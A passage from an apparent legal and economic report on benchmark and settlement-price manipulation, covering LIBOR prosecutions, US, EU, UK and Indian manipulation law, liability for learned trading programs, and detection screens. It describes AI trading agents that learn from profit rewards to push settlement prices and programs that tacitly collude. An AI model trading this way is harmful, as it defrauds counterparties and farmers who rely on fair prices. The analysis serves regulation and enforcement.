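An investigator with all of those records would still have to show that somebody broke the law, and manipulation laws differ widely in what they require about intent. Some require that the trader meant to create a false price, while under others the effect of the trades is nearly enough by itself.

Suppose a firm holds cash-settled contracts that gain $50,000 for each cent the corn settlement price rises. The firm trained its trading program on total profit, and nobody told the program to raise the settlement price. Between 13:14 and 13:15, the program buys 300 futures and lifts the settlement price by a cent. The next morning it sells them for an average of two cents a bushel less than it paid. The firm loses $30,000 on the futures and gains $50,000 on the contracts.

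Under most laws, the outcome of a case depends on what the firm's staff knew about its trading program. A firm whose staff had no idea what the program was doing is in a different legal position from one whose staff left it running after reading test results that showed it bought heavily in the settlement window only when the firm's contracts would gain.

### Fraud and the false statement

Prosecutors in London and New York charged LIBOR traders with fraud, the hardest charge to prove. They had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the traders dishonestly set out to have banks submit false rates. Appeal judges in the two cities have since disagreed about when a submission is false.

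Matthew Connolly supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York. In November 2005 he told the London colleague who made the bank's dollar submissions that his traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion and would prefer a higher rate. The colleague had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The other seven figures in the average were all 4.29%, so LIBOR was 4.29063% instead of 4.29%, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025). On $15 billion for one month, the increase was worth about $7,800.

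A jury convicted Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, in 2018, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the convictions in January 2022. The definition of LIBOR asked for the rate at which a bank "could" borrow, and trial evidence showed there was often a range of such rates. The court reasoned that any rate at which the bank could have borrowed was a true answer, whatever the motive for choosing it. According to Justia's *United States v. Connolly* (2022), prosecutors had produced no evidence that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates its traders influenced. Cooperating witnesses had called the requests wrong because they gave the bank an unfair advantage, according to NYU's *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions*, but that did not make the submitted rates false.

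The UK Supreme Court pointed out that under this test an inflated submission could never be false, since a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate. English law treats a submission as a statement of opinion, which is false if the submitter doesn't hold that opinion, even if the bank might have been able to borrow at that rate.

Tom Hayes admitted asking submitters to choose rates within the plausible range that suited his trades, but denied asking for figures they did not believe. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine, which left them nothing to decide on that point. The Supreme Court held that only the jury could decide whether the submissions reflected genuine opinions. It quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, whose trial had involved essentially the same error. However, it saw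 "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man.

In London, then, a trading motive is evidence that a submission was false, but not proof. Connolly's email didn't help show that 4.295% was false under the New York test. But under the English test, the submitter's earlier estimate of 4.29% would suggest that he didn't believe the higher figure, though he could reply that he thought both equally likely. Prosecutors therefore need records of what submitters believed as well as what traders asked for.

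Parliament has since made such cases somewhat easier. Section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to give a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark, even if the person was only reckless about whether it was false. The section also covers conduct that creates a false impression of an investment's price and may affect a benchmark, but only if the person intended to create that impression. The section applies only to benchmarks the Treasury has specified.

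The corn program submitted nothing and bought real futures at real prices, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify a false statement. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests in *Material Misrepresentations in Wire Fraud Prosecutions* that the Connolly ruling may also help defendants in spoofing and currency cases. Davis Polk, another law firm, expects the ruling to make wire fraud charges over index manipulation harder to prove. The English offense of conspiracy to defraud is broader, because it can rest on dishonest means other than a false statement. Staff at the informed firm who agreed to keep the program running, knowing that their profit would be someone else's loss, might therefore be at some risk under it.

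### Specific intent and an artificial price

US commodities law has its own ban on price manipulation, and the traditional test has four parts. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) lists them:

1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand.
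3. Such a price, known as an artificial price, existed.
4. The accused caused it.

Recklessness is not enough under this test. The CFTC kept the specific intent requirement in its Rule 180.2 so that the rule would not cover legitimate trading. For attempted manipulation, the CFTC needs to prove only the intent and some act to carry it out.

The full test has been very hard to meet. According to the law firm Skadden (2014), one CFTC commissioner lamented that the agency had won only one contested manipulation case in its first 38 years.

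*CFTC v. Wilson*, which the agency lost in 2018, is the most relevant case for settlement prices. The Chicago trading firm DRW, run by Donald Wilson, held a large long position in a rarely traded future based on interest-rate swaps. The contract's clearing house set a settlement price each day from trades in a 15-minute window. If there were no trades, it used the bids and offers on the screen, and if there were none of those, it used the rates on comparable swaps that banks traded privately.

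DRW thought those rates were too low for this contract. When interest rates rose, the holder of a long position received the gain in cash the same day and could invest it at the new, higher rate. When rates fell, the holder had to pay cash but could borrow it at the new, lower rate. Ordinary swaps did not have this advantage, so DRW calculated that the future should have a higher rate.

From January to August 2011, DRW repeatedly placed bids in the settlement window that were higher than the ordinary swap rates but lower than its own estimate of the contract's value. Nobody accepted the bids, but they still raised the settlement price, which brought DRW daily payments on the position it already held. The CFTC alleged that DRW did this on at least 118 days and gained at least $20 million.

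After a trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW on every claim. He held that the CFTC had to prove DRW meant to create an artificial price, and that wanting to affect the settlement price was not enough, because any serious bid can affect a price. He found that DRW believed its bids were below fair value and would have been glad if somebody had accepted them.

The CFTC also failed to prove that the settlement prices were artificial, because it had no reliable evidence that they were higher than the contract's fair value. It came close to arguing that the prices were artificial because DRW had tried to influence them, which would have made the third part of the test repeat the second. "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties," Sullivan wrote. The CFTC did not appeal, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling*.

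The ruling protects a trader who bids at prices it sincerely considers good, even if it also holds positions tied to the benchmark. That defense would be much weaker for the corn program's owner, because the program regularly paid more for futures than it could sell them for. The CFTC gives the example of a trader who passes over better prices to influence a volume-weighted settlement price. It considers an artificial price a "reasonably probable consequence" of such trading, so it may not need much economic analysis to prove that the price was artificial.

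The unaware firm would not meet the test, because nobody there intended to affect the price. The informed firm's staff knew that the program would push the price. Knowing this is not quite the same as intending it, but a decision to keep the program running for the profit would be strong evidence of intent.

### Can real trades in shares be manipulation?

If the program traded shares instead of corn futures, US securities law would apply. One section of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans trading that moves a share's price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell it. This wording fits a pump and dump better than a benchmark scheme, because a trader whose contract settles on the closing price doesn't need to induce others to trade.

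The SEC therefore often relies on section 10(b), which bans any "manipulative or deceptive device". It must then prove scienter, a guilty state of mind. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough, because the word "manipulative" implies intentional or willful conduct. Most appeals courts have since accepted recklessness as well.

The SEC must also prove a manipulative act, and courts disagree about whether the trader's purpose alone can make ordinary purchases and sales manipulative. *United States v. Mulheren* (1991) involved a price that worked much like a benchmark. In October 1985 the speculator Ivan Boesky wanted to sell a large block of Gulf & Western shares back to the company at $45, but the company would pay only the latest market price, which was slightly lower. John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares, the price reached $45, and the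 sale went through. Mulheren lost about $64,000 on his own shares.

The appeals court in New York overturned Mulheren's conviction. The judges had misgivings about the theory that buying shares solely to raise their price is a crime. They accepted it for the sake of argument but found too little evidence that raising the price had been his only purpose.

The same court was more equivocal in *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007). ATSI had sold investors preferred shares that converted into more ordinary shares the lower the market price was, and it accused them of selling its shares short to push the price down. The court dismissed the claim because short selling, even in large volumes, is not manipulation unless the seller also does something that creates a false impression of the share's value. But it also wrote that sometimes only scienter separates manipulation from legitimate trading.

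Other rulings also differ. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), another dispute over short selling and convertible securities, the appeals court in Philadelphia required some deception beyond the trades themselves. In *Koch v. SEC* (2015), the appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's case against an investment adviser who had ordered late-day purchases of thinly traded bank shares to raise the values of clients' accounts. The court held that manipulation requires intent but need not succeed.

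The case most like the example is *SEC v. Lek Securities* (2017). The SEC alleged that Avalon, a trading firm, bought and sold shares at a loss to move the prices of options on them, and made more on the options than it lost on the shares. A federal judge in New York held that real trades on an open market could be manipulative because of the trader's purpose, and in 2019 a jury found Avalon liable.

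A genuine hedge does not always protect a trader from a manipulation claim either. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), investors alleged that the bank had bought volatility futures as a hedge while knowing that its purchases would destroy the value of notes it had sold. They also alleged that it had issued millions more of the notes beforehand to make the effect worse. The appeals court in New York allowed the claim to proceed.

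In a court that followed *Lek*, the informed firm would face a serious risk of liability, because its losses on the shares and larger gains on the contracts would be good evidence of its purpose. In Philadelphia it could argue that it had deceived nobody. The unaware firm would probably win in either court for lack of scienter, unless the SEC could prove recklessness.

### When recklessness is enough

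After the financial crisis, Congress gave the CFTC a second ban on manipulation, modeled on section 10(b). Under Rule 180.1, which took effect in August 2011, the CFTC needs to prove only recklessness, not actual knowledge or an artificial price. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct that "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that the person almost certainly knew what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes are not violations. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that Congress meant to adopt the scienter requirement of securities law along with its wording, and that the CFTC's rule could lead courts to misapply that requirement.

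DRW's bidding ended before the new Rule 180.1 took effect, so the CFTC couldn't use the rule in that case. NYU's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* describes a 2015 ruling in a case against the food company Kraft, in which a federal court in Chicago held that the rule covers only manipulation that involves fraud or deception. The rule might therefore not have helped against DRW, whose bids were visible offers that anyone could have accepted.

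The CFTC accused Kraft of buying about $90 million of wheat futures that it never meant to use, to push down the price of wheat in the cash market. The court let the case continue because the purchases could have misled others into thinking Kraft would take delivery of the wheat. By the same reasoning, the corn program's purchases might have sent a false signal of demand. But this argument would be weaker for a burst of anonymous buying than for a large position held by a well-known user of wheat.

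A separate ban covers intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, and it does not require proof of deception. In guidance from 2013, the CFTC applies the same definition of recklessness and does not require intent to manipulate. It defines the closing period broadly, to include the time when an exchange determines a daily settlement price, the day a future expires, and any window in which cash-market trades help set a settlement price. Building up a large position before the closing period or placing orders that never trade can also violate the ban.

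However, a large effect on the settlement price is not enough. The trader must also have disregarded orderly trading, and the CFTC's signs of an orderly market include a rational relationship between one price and the next, and price changes that match the volume of trades. The corn program could have spread its 300 purchases evenly over the minute and raised the price in small, regular steps. That would have been just as profitable but might not have looked disorderly, so the clause is better suited to sudden, sharp bursts of orders than to carefully paced buying.

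The guidance is also unclear about carelessness. The CFTC says negligence is not a violation, but it will consider what a trader "knew or should have known". "Should have known" is the usual language of negligence. The CFTC also recommends that traders assess market conditions before placing an order. CME Group objected that doing this before every order was impractical in markets that operate in milliseconds. The objection is weaker for a program whose developers can test in advance how it behaves near the close.

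Under either rule, the unaware firm's position depends on how obvious the danger was. In 2026, a firm might be reckless if it trained a program on total profit, including profit from contracts that settle on the price of what the program trades, and never checked what the program did in the settlement window. The same conduct would have been harder to call reckless before researchers had shown that programs could learn this behavior. The informed firm could hardly deny recklessness, so its best defenses would be that it had deceived nobody and that trading had remained orderly.

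US law bans traders from buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, regardless of intent. But the CFTC generally applies this ban only where software does not automatically match orders at the best price, so it would rarely apply to a program trading on an electronic exchange.

### Laws based on the effect of the trades

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, trading is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It is also manipulation if it secures, or is likely to secure, a price at "an abnormal or artificial level". Both tests concern the effect of the trades, and neither mentions intent. The UK kept this wording when it left the EU.

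The article then gives examples, including trades at the close that are likely to mislead people who rely on the closing price. A separate clause on benchmarks bans providing inputs that a person "knew, or ought to have known" were false, and also "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark". Negligence is enough for false inputs. For other behavior, the clause doesn't expressly require any state of mind, although a defendant could argue that nobody "manipulates" a calculation by accident.

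European courts have read similar wording strictly. In *Winterflood Securities v FSA* (2010), decided under an earlier UK law, the Court of Appeal held that the regulator could fine a market maker without proving that the firm intended to abuse the market. In the *IMC Securities* case (2011), also under older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an abnormal price doesn't have to last for any minimum time. Distorting a price only during a one-minute settlement window can therefore be enough for manipulation.

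Traders have a defense if they prove that they acted for legitimate reasons and that their trading followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. Regulators have approved very few, so the defense is narrow. A company that sells a large hedge at the close would usually do better to argue that its trades gave no false signal and produced no artificial price.

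If the program bought wheat futures in Paris instead of corn futures in Chicago, even the unaware firm could face a fine. The regulator would still have to show that a small price rise was abnormal or that the purchases were misleading. That could be difficult with only one day's trades, but would be much easier with a long record of the program losing money on futures whenever the firm's contracts stood to gain. What the staff knew would mostly affect the size of the penalty.

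European law sets a stricter test for crimes than for fines. A 2014 EU directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least in serious cases and when the person acted intentionally. In the UK, the general offense of creating a misleading impression about an investment also requires intent to create that impression.

India's securities rules address the problem most directly. SEBI's regulations on fraudulent and unfair trading prohibit manipulating the price of a security, and since 2019 this has expressly included "influencing or manipulating the reference price or bench mark price" of securities. The clause applies to acts "amounting to manipulation", so a trader with an honest reason for placing a large order in a settlement window can argue that the order is not covered, even though "influencing", read literally, would cover it.

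The regulations also define fraud to include certain acts "whether in a deceitful manner or not". In *SEBI v. Kishore R. Ajmera* (2016), India's Supreme Court allowed SEBI to infer manipulation from the circumstances on the balance of probability, without direct evidence of a plan. SEBI is relying on this kind of inference against Jane Street and could do the same against the unaware firm that owns the program. The firm would then need to explain its losing purchases and larger gains another way.

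| Law | State of mind required | What else the authority must prove | Unaware firm | Informed firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud | A false or deceptive statement, beyond reasonable doubt | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| UK conspiracy to defraud | Dishonesty and intent to cause loss | An agreement between people, beyond reasonable doubt | Not liable | Possibly liable |
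| US commodities, price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Ability, an artificial price and causation | Not liable | Liable if the price was artificial |
| US securities, section 10(b) | Intent, or recklessness in most courts | A manipulative act, which for some courts requires more than real trades | Probably not liable | Depends on the court |
| US commodities, Rule 180.1 | Recklessness | Fraud or deception, according to the Kraft ruling | Liable only if the danger was obvious and the buying misled others | Liable if the buying misled others |
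| US commodities, closing period | Recklessness | Disregard for orderly trading | Liable only if the danger was obvious and trading was disorderly | Liable if trading was disorderly |
| India, reference prices | None stated | Manipulation, on the balance of probability | Possibly liable | Probably liable |
| EU and UK, fines for trading | None stated | A false signal or abnormal price, or the likelihood of one | Liable if the effect is proved | Liable if the effect is proved |

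## Who is responsible when the strategy was learned by a machine?

The legal scholars Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman describe a gap in manipulation law in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*. A trading program can do, without anyone planning it, what would probably be unlawful if a person had planned it. Their evidence is the simulated market in which programs rewarded only for profit learned to push a VWAP. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, explains that both main parts of a US manipulation claim are hard to prove in such cases. The regulator must prove a guilty state of mind, which perhaps nobody at the firm had, and a manipulative act, when all the program did was trade.

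Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, points out that an algorithm cannot legally form scienter (intent or knowledge of wrongdoing), so a court has to look for it in the people behind the program. This is fairly easy when they wrote its instructions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal assessed the seller's knowledge by looking at what the programmer knew. The trial judge had stressed that this program only followed its instructions, and he expected the law to develop for AI. A learning program is a harder case because its developer chooses the reward and the training, but not the rule for when to buy.

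### Three firms with the same trades

Suppose three firms each run the corn program that buys 300 futures in the settlement window, loses $30,000 on them and gains $50,000 on the firm's contracts. The first firm's staff trained twenty versions of the program, saw in tests that one made its money by lifting the settlement price, and chose it for that reason. At the second firm, the surveillance system flagged the buying near the close, but a manager dismissed the alerts because the program was profitable. The third firm tested its program carefully, found nothing wrong and could not reasonably have known what it would do.

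In a speech at Yale Law School in February 2024, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, distinguished programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm. He expected most AI manipulation to be programmable or predictable, and left the question of liability for truly unpredictable harm largely to the courts.

Firms will find it harder to argue that they could not have known, because researchers such as Tsaknaki and colleagues now warn that learning agents may discover manipulative strategies. A firm that trained its program only on recorded prices has a better excuse. In his paper on his pump-and-dump experiment, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta concludes that builders who train this way need not worry about unintended manipulation. This holds only if the program stops learning when it goes live. In *The Agentic Regulator*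 (2025), Kurshan, Balch and Byrd criticize the usual practice of validating a financial model once and assuming that it stays the same. A firm that tested its program in March and let it keep learning until October would know little about how the program behaved by then.

Several programs may also manipulate prices together even if none of them did so in its own firm's tests. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper by the economist Itay Goldstein for the European Central Bank, describes an experiment he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The programs could plan ahead, and they traded alongside people who buy when prices rise. After good news, the programs pushed the price above the asset's true value and sold as it came back down, without communicating. Goldstein warns that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. A firm that can test only its own program might miss this kind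 of manipulation despite testing in good faith.

### Reading intent from the reward and the records

Rewarding an agent for total profit is weak evidence that a firm intended manipulation, since every trading firm wants profit and human traders' bonuses reward it too. Rewarding the agent for raising the settlement price would be nearly conclusive evidence. The evidence would fall between these if a court learned that a developer had suggested removing the firm's contracts from the reward and a manager had refused because profits would fall.

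If a firm chooses a version of a trading program because it moves the price, that is little different from writing the strategy by hand. The firm should be liable for intentional manipulation if the test records survive to show why it chose that version. Continuing to use the program after an alert is also good evidence of intent, and it becomes stronger with each alert. A single alert may be a false alarm, but a manager will struggle to claim ignorance after thirty alerts and a month of profits that depend on the settlement price.

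Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that automation should make familiar kinds of manipulation easier to prove, because every order leaves a record and authorities can ask for the code. Her examples include Navinder Sarao, the British trader whom US authorities later charged with spoofing on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash. The code is less helpful when a program has learned its strategy, because the strategy is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody wrote. The training records and test results would be more informative.

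Fletcher is more pessimistic. She considers it nearly impossible to establish the intent of the person behind an algorithm except in the most egregious cases, and fears that manipulators will use algorithms to hide what they are doing. She is probably too pessimistic about settlement prices, because if a program regularly loses money in the same minute of the day, the losses will be obvious in the firm's own accounts and somebody there will usually ask why.

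In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposes a sliding scale for the legal tests of intent and causation. Courts would keep the ordinary tests when people supervise the AI or can see how it reaches its decisions, and relax them when it acts alone or nobody can explain it. This would remove much of the advantage of running an opaque program unsupervised, though courts would have to decide how opaque a program must be before they relax the tests.

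Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued in 2021 that "black box" trading programs can undermine legal tests of causation as well as intent. In the corn example, a regulator could show fairly easily that the orders moved the price. It would be harder to link those orders to a particular person's decision, especially if one team chose the reward, another built the simulator and a third signed the contracts.

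A recklessness standard covers a firm that ignored its alerts, but it also discourages testing, because a firm that runs fewer tests will receive fewer warnings that it could be blamed for ignoring. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge, but they usually need evidence that somebody suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

### Failure to supervise

A duty to supervise addresses this problem directly, because failing to supervise is itself a violation. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires brokers and other firms registered with the agency to supervise their staff's work diligently. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, argues that the CFTC could apply this rule when a program's trades resemble banging the close. The agency would have to show that the firm either lacked an adequate system for supervising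 the people who ran the program or had one and didn't use it diligently. It would not have to prove anyone's intent, or even that the trades broke another rule.

The CFTC has already used the regulation against firms whose software harmed customers. In 2011 it settled with FXCM, a currency dealer. When prices changed between a customer's order and its execution, FXCM's trading platform passed on the unfavorable changes to the customer but not the favorable ones. The agency did not allege fraud, but FXCM paid it a $6 million penalty and returned about $8.3 million to customers. Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that the agency could no longer assume there were "no violations absent a person holding the smoking gun".

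In a 2001 case, the CFTC faulted the broker LFG for not questioning customer orders that looked like wash sales, which are trades that only appear to change a position. The agency concluded that the orders were probably not wash sales but were odd enough that LFG should have asked about them. By the same reasoning, a broker should ask about a program that keeps buying at a loss in the settlement window.

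Both the firm that wanted the result and the firm that ignored its alerts would fail this test. The firm that could not have known would pass if it had tested the program's trading near the close and set up alerts. Scopino thinks a reasonably prudent firm would have automated alerts for suspicious patterns, so a firm with none could be liable even if its staff did not know what the program was doing.

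However, the regulation applies only to firms that have to register. A grain company that trades for itself usually doesn't, so the CFTC could use the regulation against its broker but not against the company. People who lose money on a false settlement price cannot sue under the regulation either. Most of the cases also involved another violation, and FXCM settled, so a court might not accept as broad a reading as Scopino's. He suggests the CFTC could write a clearer rule, or make registered firms liable for negligence when their automated systems distort prices. US law already applies a negligence standard to some kinds of fraud by commodity trading advisers.

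### Should the law drop intent?

Fletcher would drop the scienter requirement and base liability on the harm an algorithm does to the market. She argues that punishment deters people only if it is reasonably certain, and that having to prove intent makes it uncertain. Fairness also supports this approach, since a farmer who receives a cent less per bushel because of a false settlement price loses the same amount whether a trader planned the manipulation or a program learned it.

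The main objection to a rule based only on a trade's effect is that honest traders move prices too. A grain company that closes a hedge of 1,000 futures in the settlement window may lower the price more than a manipulator who sells 100. Under such a rule, the company would be the worse offender. To avoid a fine, it might sell at another time and risk getting a different price from the one it owes its farmers. If many hedgers did this, fewer people would trade in the window and a manipulator could move the price more cheaply.

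A regulator could reduce the problem by penalizing only traders who gained from pushing the price. This would spare a fully hedged grain company, which gains nothing when the price falls. But suppose the company owed farmers for 5 million bushels and had hedged only 4 million, with 800 futures. It would gain $10,000 from each one-cent fall, although its sales were just as honest. The regulator would have to ignore small exposures or let the company explain its reasons, and the second option would again require the regulator to consider the company's purpose.

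In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher (2018) had already proposed a narrower test, under which open-market trades would count as manipulation only if they impede the market's efficiency and undermine its integrity. This test would protect many large orders, but judges would have to decide when a price change makes a market less efficient, and economists often disagree about that.

European regulators can already fine traders without proving intent. Closing auctions remain among the busiest parts of the European trading day, so the rule has evidently not driven large honest orders away. That may be partly because regulators choose their cases with care. But removing the need to prove intent has not solved the problem of learning programs. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that the Market Abuse Regulation was designed for people and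 rule-based algorithms. Azzutti argues in *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* that the regulation's liability rules can still fail to deter manipulation by AI.

The objections are stronger when someone could go to prison. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that removing intent from criminal law in particular is not straightforward. Most people would not call a firm criminal if it could not have known about the manipulation, even if it should perhaps give back the money.

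Yadav doubts that any standard liability rule suits automated markets. If regulators must prove intent, careless firms escape liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm can take reasonable care and still cause enormous losses. Strict liability would produce frequent and rather arbitrary violations, because errors in predictive programs are unavoidable. The losses could also exceed what the firm can pay. She was thinking largely of programs with preset instructions and of accidents like the Flash Crash. Her objection to strict liability is weaker when an agent has learned to push a settlement price, because the firm has made a profit that a regulator can at least take back.

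The FAIRR Act, a compromise that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would have removed the scienter requirement for violations of US securities law by an AI system, unless whoever deployed the system "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as essentially a negligence standard. The firm that could not have known would probably escape liability, while the other two would be liable.

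The bill had two weaknesses as a remedy for benchmark manipulation. It changed only securities law, so it would not have covered corn futures. It also left the meaning of a manipulative act unclear. Some US courts treat real trades as manipulative only because of the trader's purpose, and without a need to prove purpose, little distinguishes manipulation from a large hedge. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

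### Lighter penalties, applied sooner

Barr and his co-authors want to change enforcement as well as the legal test. Regulators now rely mostly on severe penalties after the event, which require demanding proof. Rauterberg favors having regulators put more effort into rules that prevent harmful trading, and use smaller sanctions that don't require proof of malice. He expects this to be far simpler in trading than in policing online posts about investments, because orders already pass through brokers and exchanges that can act as gatekeepers.

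The corn program shows why a smaller penalty might deter a firm better than a large fine. The program earns $20,000 a day after its trading losses. A $5 million fine would remove the incentive if the firm expected to pay it for one day in 250, but if nobody can prove intent, the firm may expect never to pay it. Suppose instead that the regulator can take back the $50,000 the contracts gained, without having to prove intent. The firm then loses $30,000 each day it is caught, and the strategy stops being profitable once the regulator catches it on more than 40% of days. Taking back only the $20,000 would not be enough, because the firm would still profit on every day the regulator missed.

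Forty percent is a high rate, and to reach it a regulator would need to routinely see both the futures and the contracts. A firm that manipulates on purpose could also treat small penalties as an ordinary business cost, so the proposal works best if severe penalties remain available for such firms.

### Brokers and developers

Regulators can already punish brokers for what their customers' programs do. In 2013 the US stock market's self-regulators imposed a record fine on the broker Newedge for failing to stop clients who used computers to spoof and mark the close. Scopino quotes a report that the clients' trading had continued for nearly four years despite concerns from employees, exchanges and an independent consultant. Robinhood's statement that it does not supervise customers' AI agents may therefore offer it little protection if its own systems keep flagging the same account.

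However, a broker may see only half of the scheme, because the futures can be held at one firm and the contracts that gain from them at another. Yadav would also make exchanges contribute when a trading firm cannot cover the losses its algorithms cause. She argues that exchanges are well placed to watch fast trading but reluctant to discipline the firms that pay them fees.

Developers are further from the trades, and US prosecutors failed to convict even one whose customer wanted to spoof. Jitesh Thakkar's company built software that Sarao used, and the Justice Department charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding the spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. A company that sells a general trading agent without knowing which contracts its customer holds would be even harder to convict. A company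 would have a weaker defense if it had designed a reward that included the customer's contracts, or had seen manipulation in its own tests and said nothing.

The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will do little to help victims of manipulation. The rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as those caused by a manipulated settlement price.

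### What authorities said in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built the tools or bought them. A separate circular that month, on algorithmic trading by retail investors, treats the broker as the principal and any outside algorithm provider as its agent. A regulated firm therefore cannot pass responsibility to its software supplier, although SEBI must still show that the trades amounted to manipulation.

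California took a similar approach to civil lawsuits. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system has been barred from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Other authorities described the risk without settling who is liable. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, wrote in December 2025 that a poorly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. After that warning, a brokerage that ignores the problem will find it harder to claim it didn't know about the risk. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of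 2026 what it expects of senior managers when their firms' AI causes harm.

Practicing lawyers still treat the central question as open. Joe Hall, in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), writes that manipulation law has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. Its examples of such algorithms come from academic studies.

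The best-known enforcement cases over automated trading, including those against Athena and Sarao, all concern strategies that people designed. Regulators may have investigated a learned strategy without announcing it, and a settlement can describe a program's trades without revealing whether a person designed the strategy or the program learned it.

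## Can detection methods tell manipulation from hedging?

Detection methods that use only prices and orders often can't distinguish manipulation from hedging, because an honest hedger may need to trade at the settlement price and can move it as far as a manipulator can. Data on a trader's other positions help much more, although some honest traders still look exactly like manipulators.

### Screens on submitted rates

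A screen is a statistical test for patterns in data that honest behavior would rarely produce. For LIBOR, banks submitted estimates and didn't need to trade, so screens had to allow for honest differences of opinion about what a bank would pay to borrow, but not for hedging.

In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared the borrowing rates that banks submitted with the cost of insuring against the banks' default. Lenders should charge a bank more when that insurance becomes expensive, but several banks were still submitting low rates. The newspaper acknowledged that this didn't prove they were lying.

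In *Libor Manipulation?* (2012), Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues compared LIBOR with other short-term rates, looked for anomalies in individual banks' submissions, and checked those submissions against the price of default insurance. They found some anomalies but concluded that the evidence didn't fit a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. According to Abrantes-Metz and Metz in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, an early version of the paper appeared in August 2008, before the large investigations. The screens had therefore detected anomalies nearly four years before Barclays settled, but hadn't identified them as manipulation.

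Screens are better at finding large, lasting errors than small changes made to help a trader. Any bank could explain a change as small as Deutsche Bank's, from 4.29% to 4.295%, as an honest difference of opinion. Yet even a few false submissions can matter. *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* (Braml, 2016) showed in a simulation that even one bank could strongly influence the rate, and also found conspicuous behavior in certain periods.

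### Learning from prosecuted cases

*Measuring closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2007) compares ordinary trading with hand-collected cases of manipulated closing prices that authorities had proved or settled. On manipulated days, the price moved more at the end of the session, trading increased, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The price then moved back the next morning. The paper combines these signs into an index of how likely and how intense manipulation was, which others can apply to markets with no prosecutions.

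Honest trading can produce the same signs as manipulation. Investors judge index funds against closing prices, so the funds have good reason to trade at the close, when a large order can temporarily move the price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, found that a significant share of manipulation occurs at the end of a month or quarter, especially in shares that institutions own heavily. But many funds also rebalance their holdings on those days.

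*Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, a thesis based on prosecutions in the US and Canada, estimates that 1.1% of closing prices are manipulated, with about 300 undetected or unprosecuted cases for every prosecuted one. These figures imply one prosecution for roughly every 27,000 closing prices. The same number of prosecutions could result if only 0.1% of prices were manipulated and authorities prosecuted one case in 27. The thesis chooses between these possibilities by modelling separately what makes manipulation likely and what makes detection likely, so its 1.1% estimate depends heavily on whether those models are right.

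### The VIX dispute

The longest argument over hedging and manipulation concerns the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The Chicago exchange Cboe calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options that are "out of the money", meaning they would pay nothing if they expired at today's index level. The contribution of each option to the calculation is proportional to

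option price × gap between neighboring strikes / strike²

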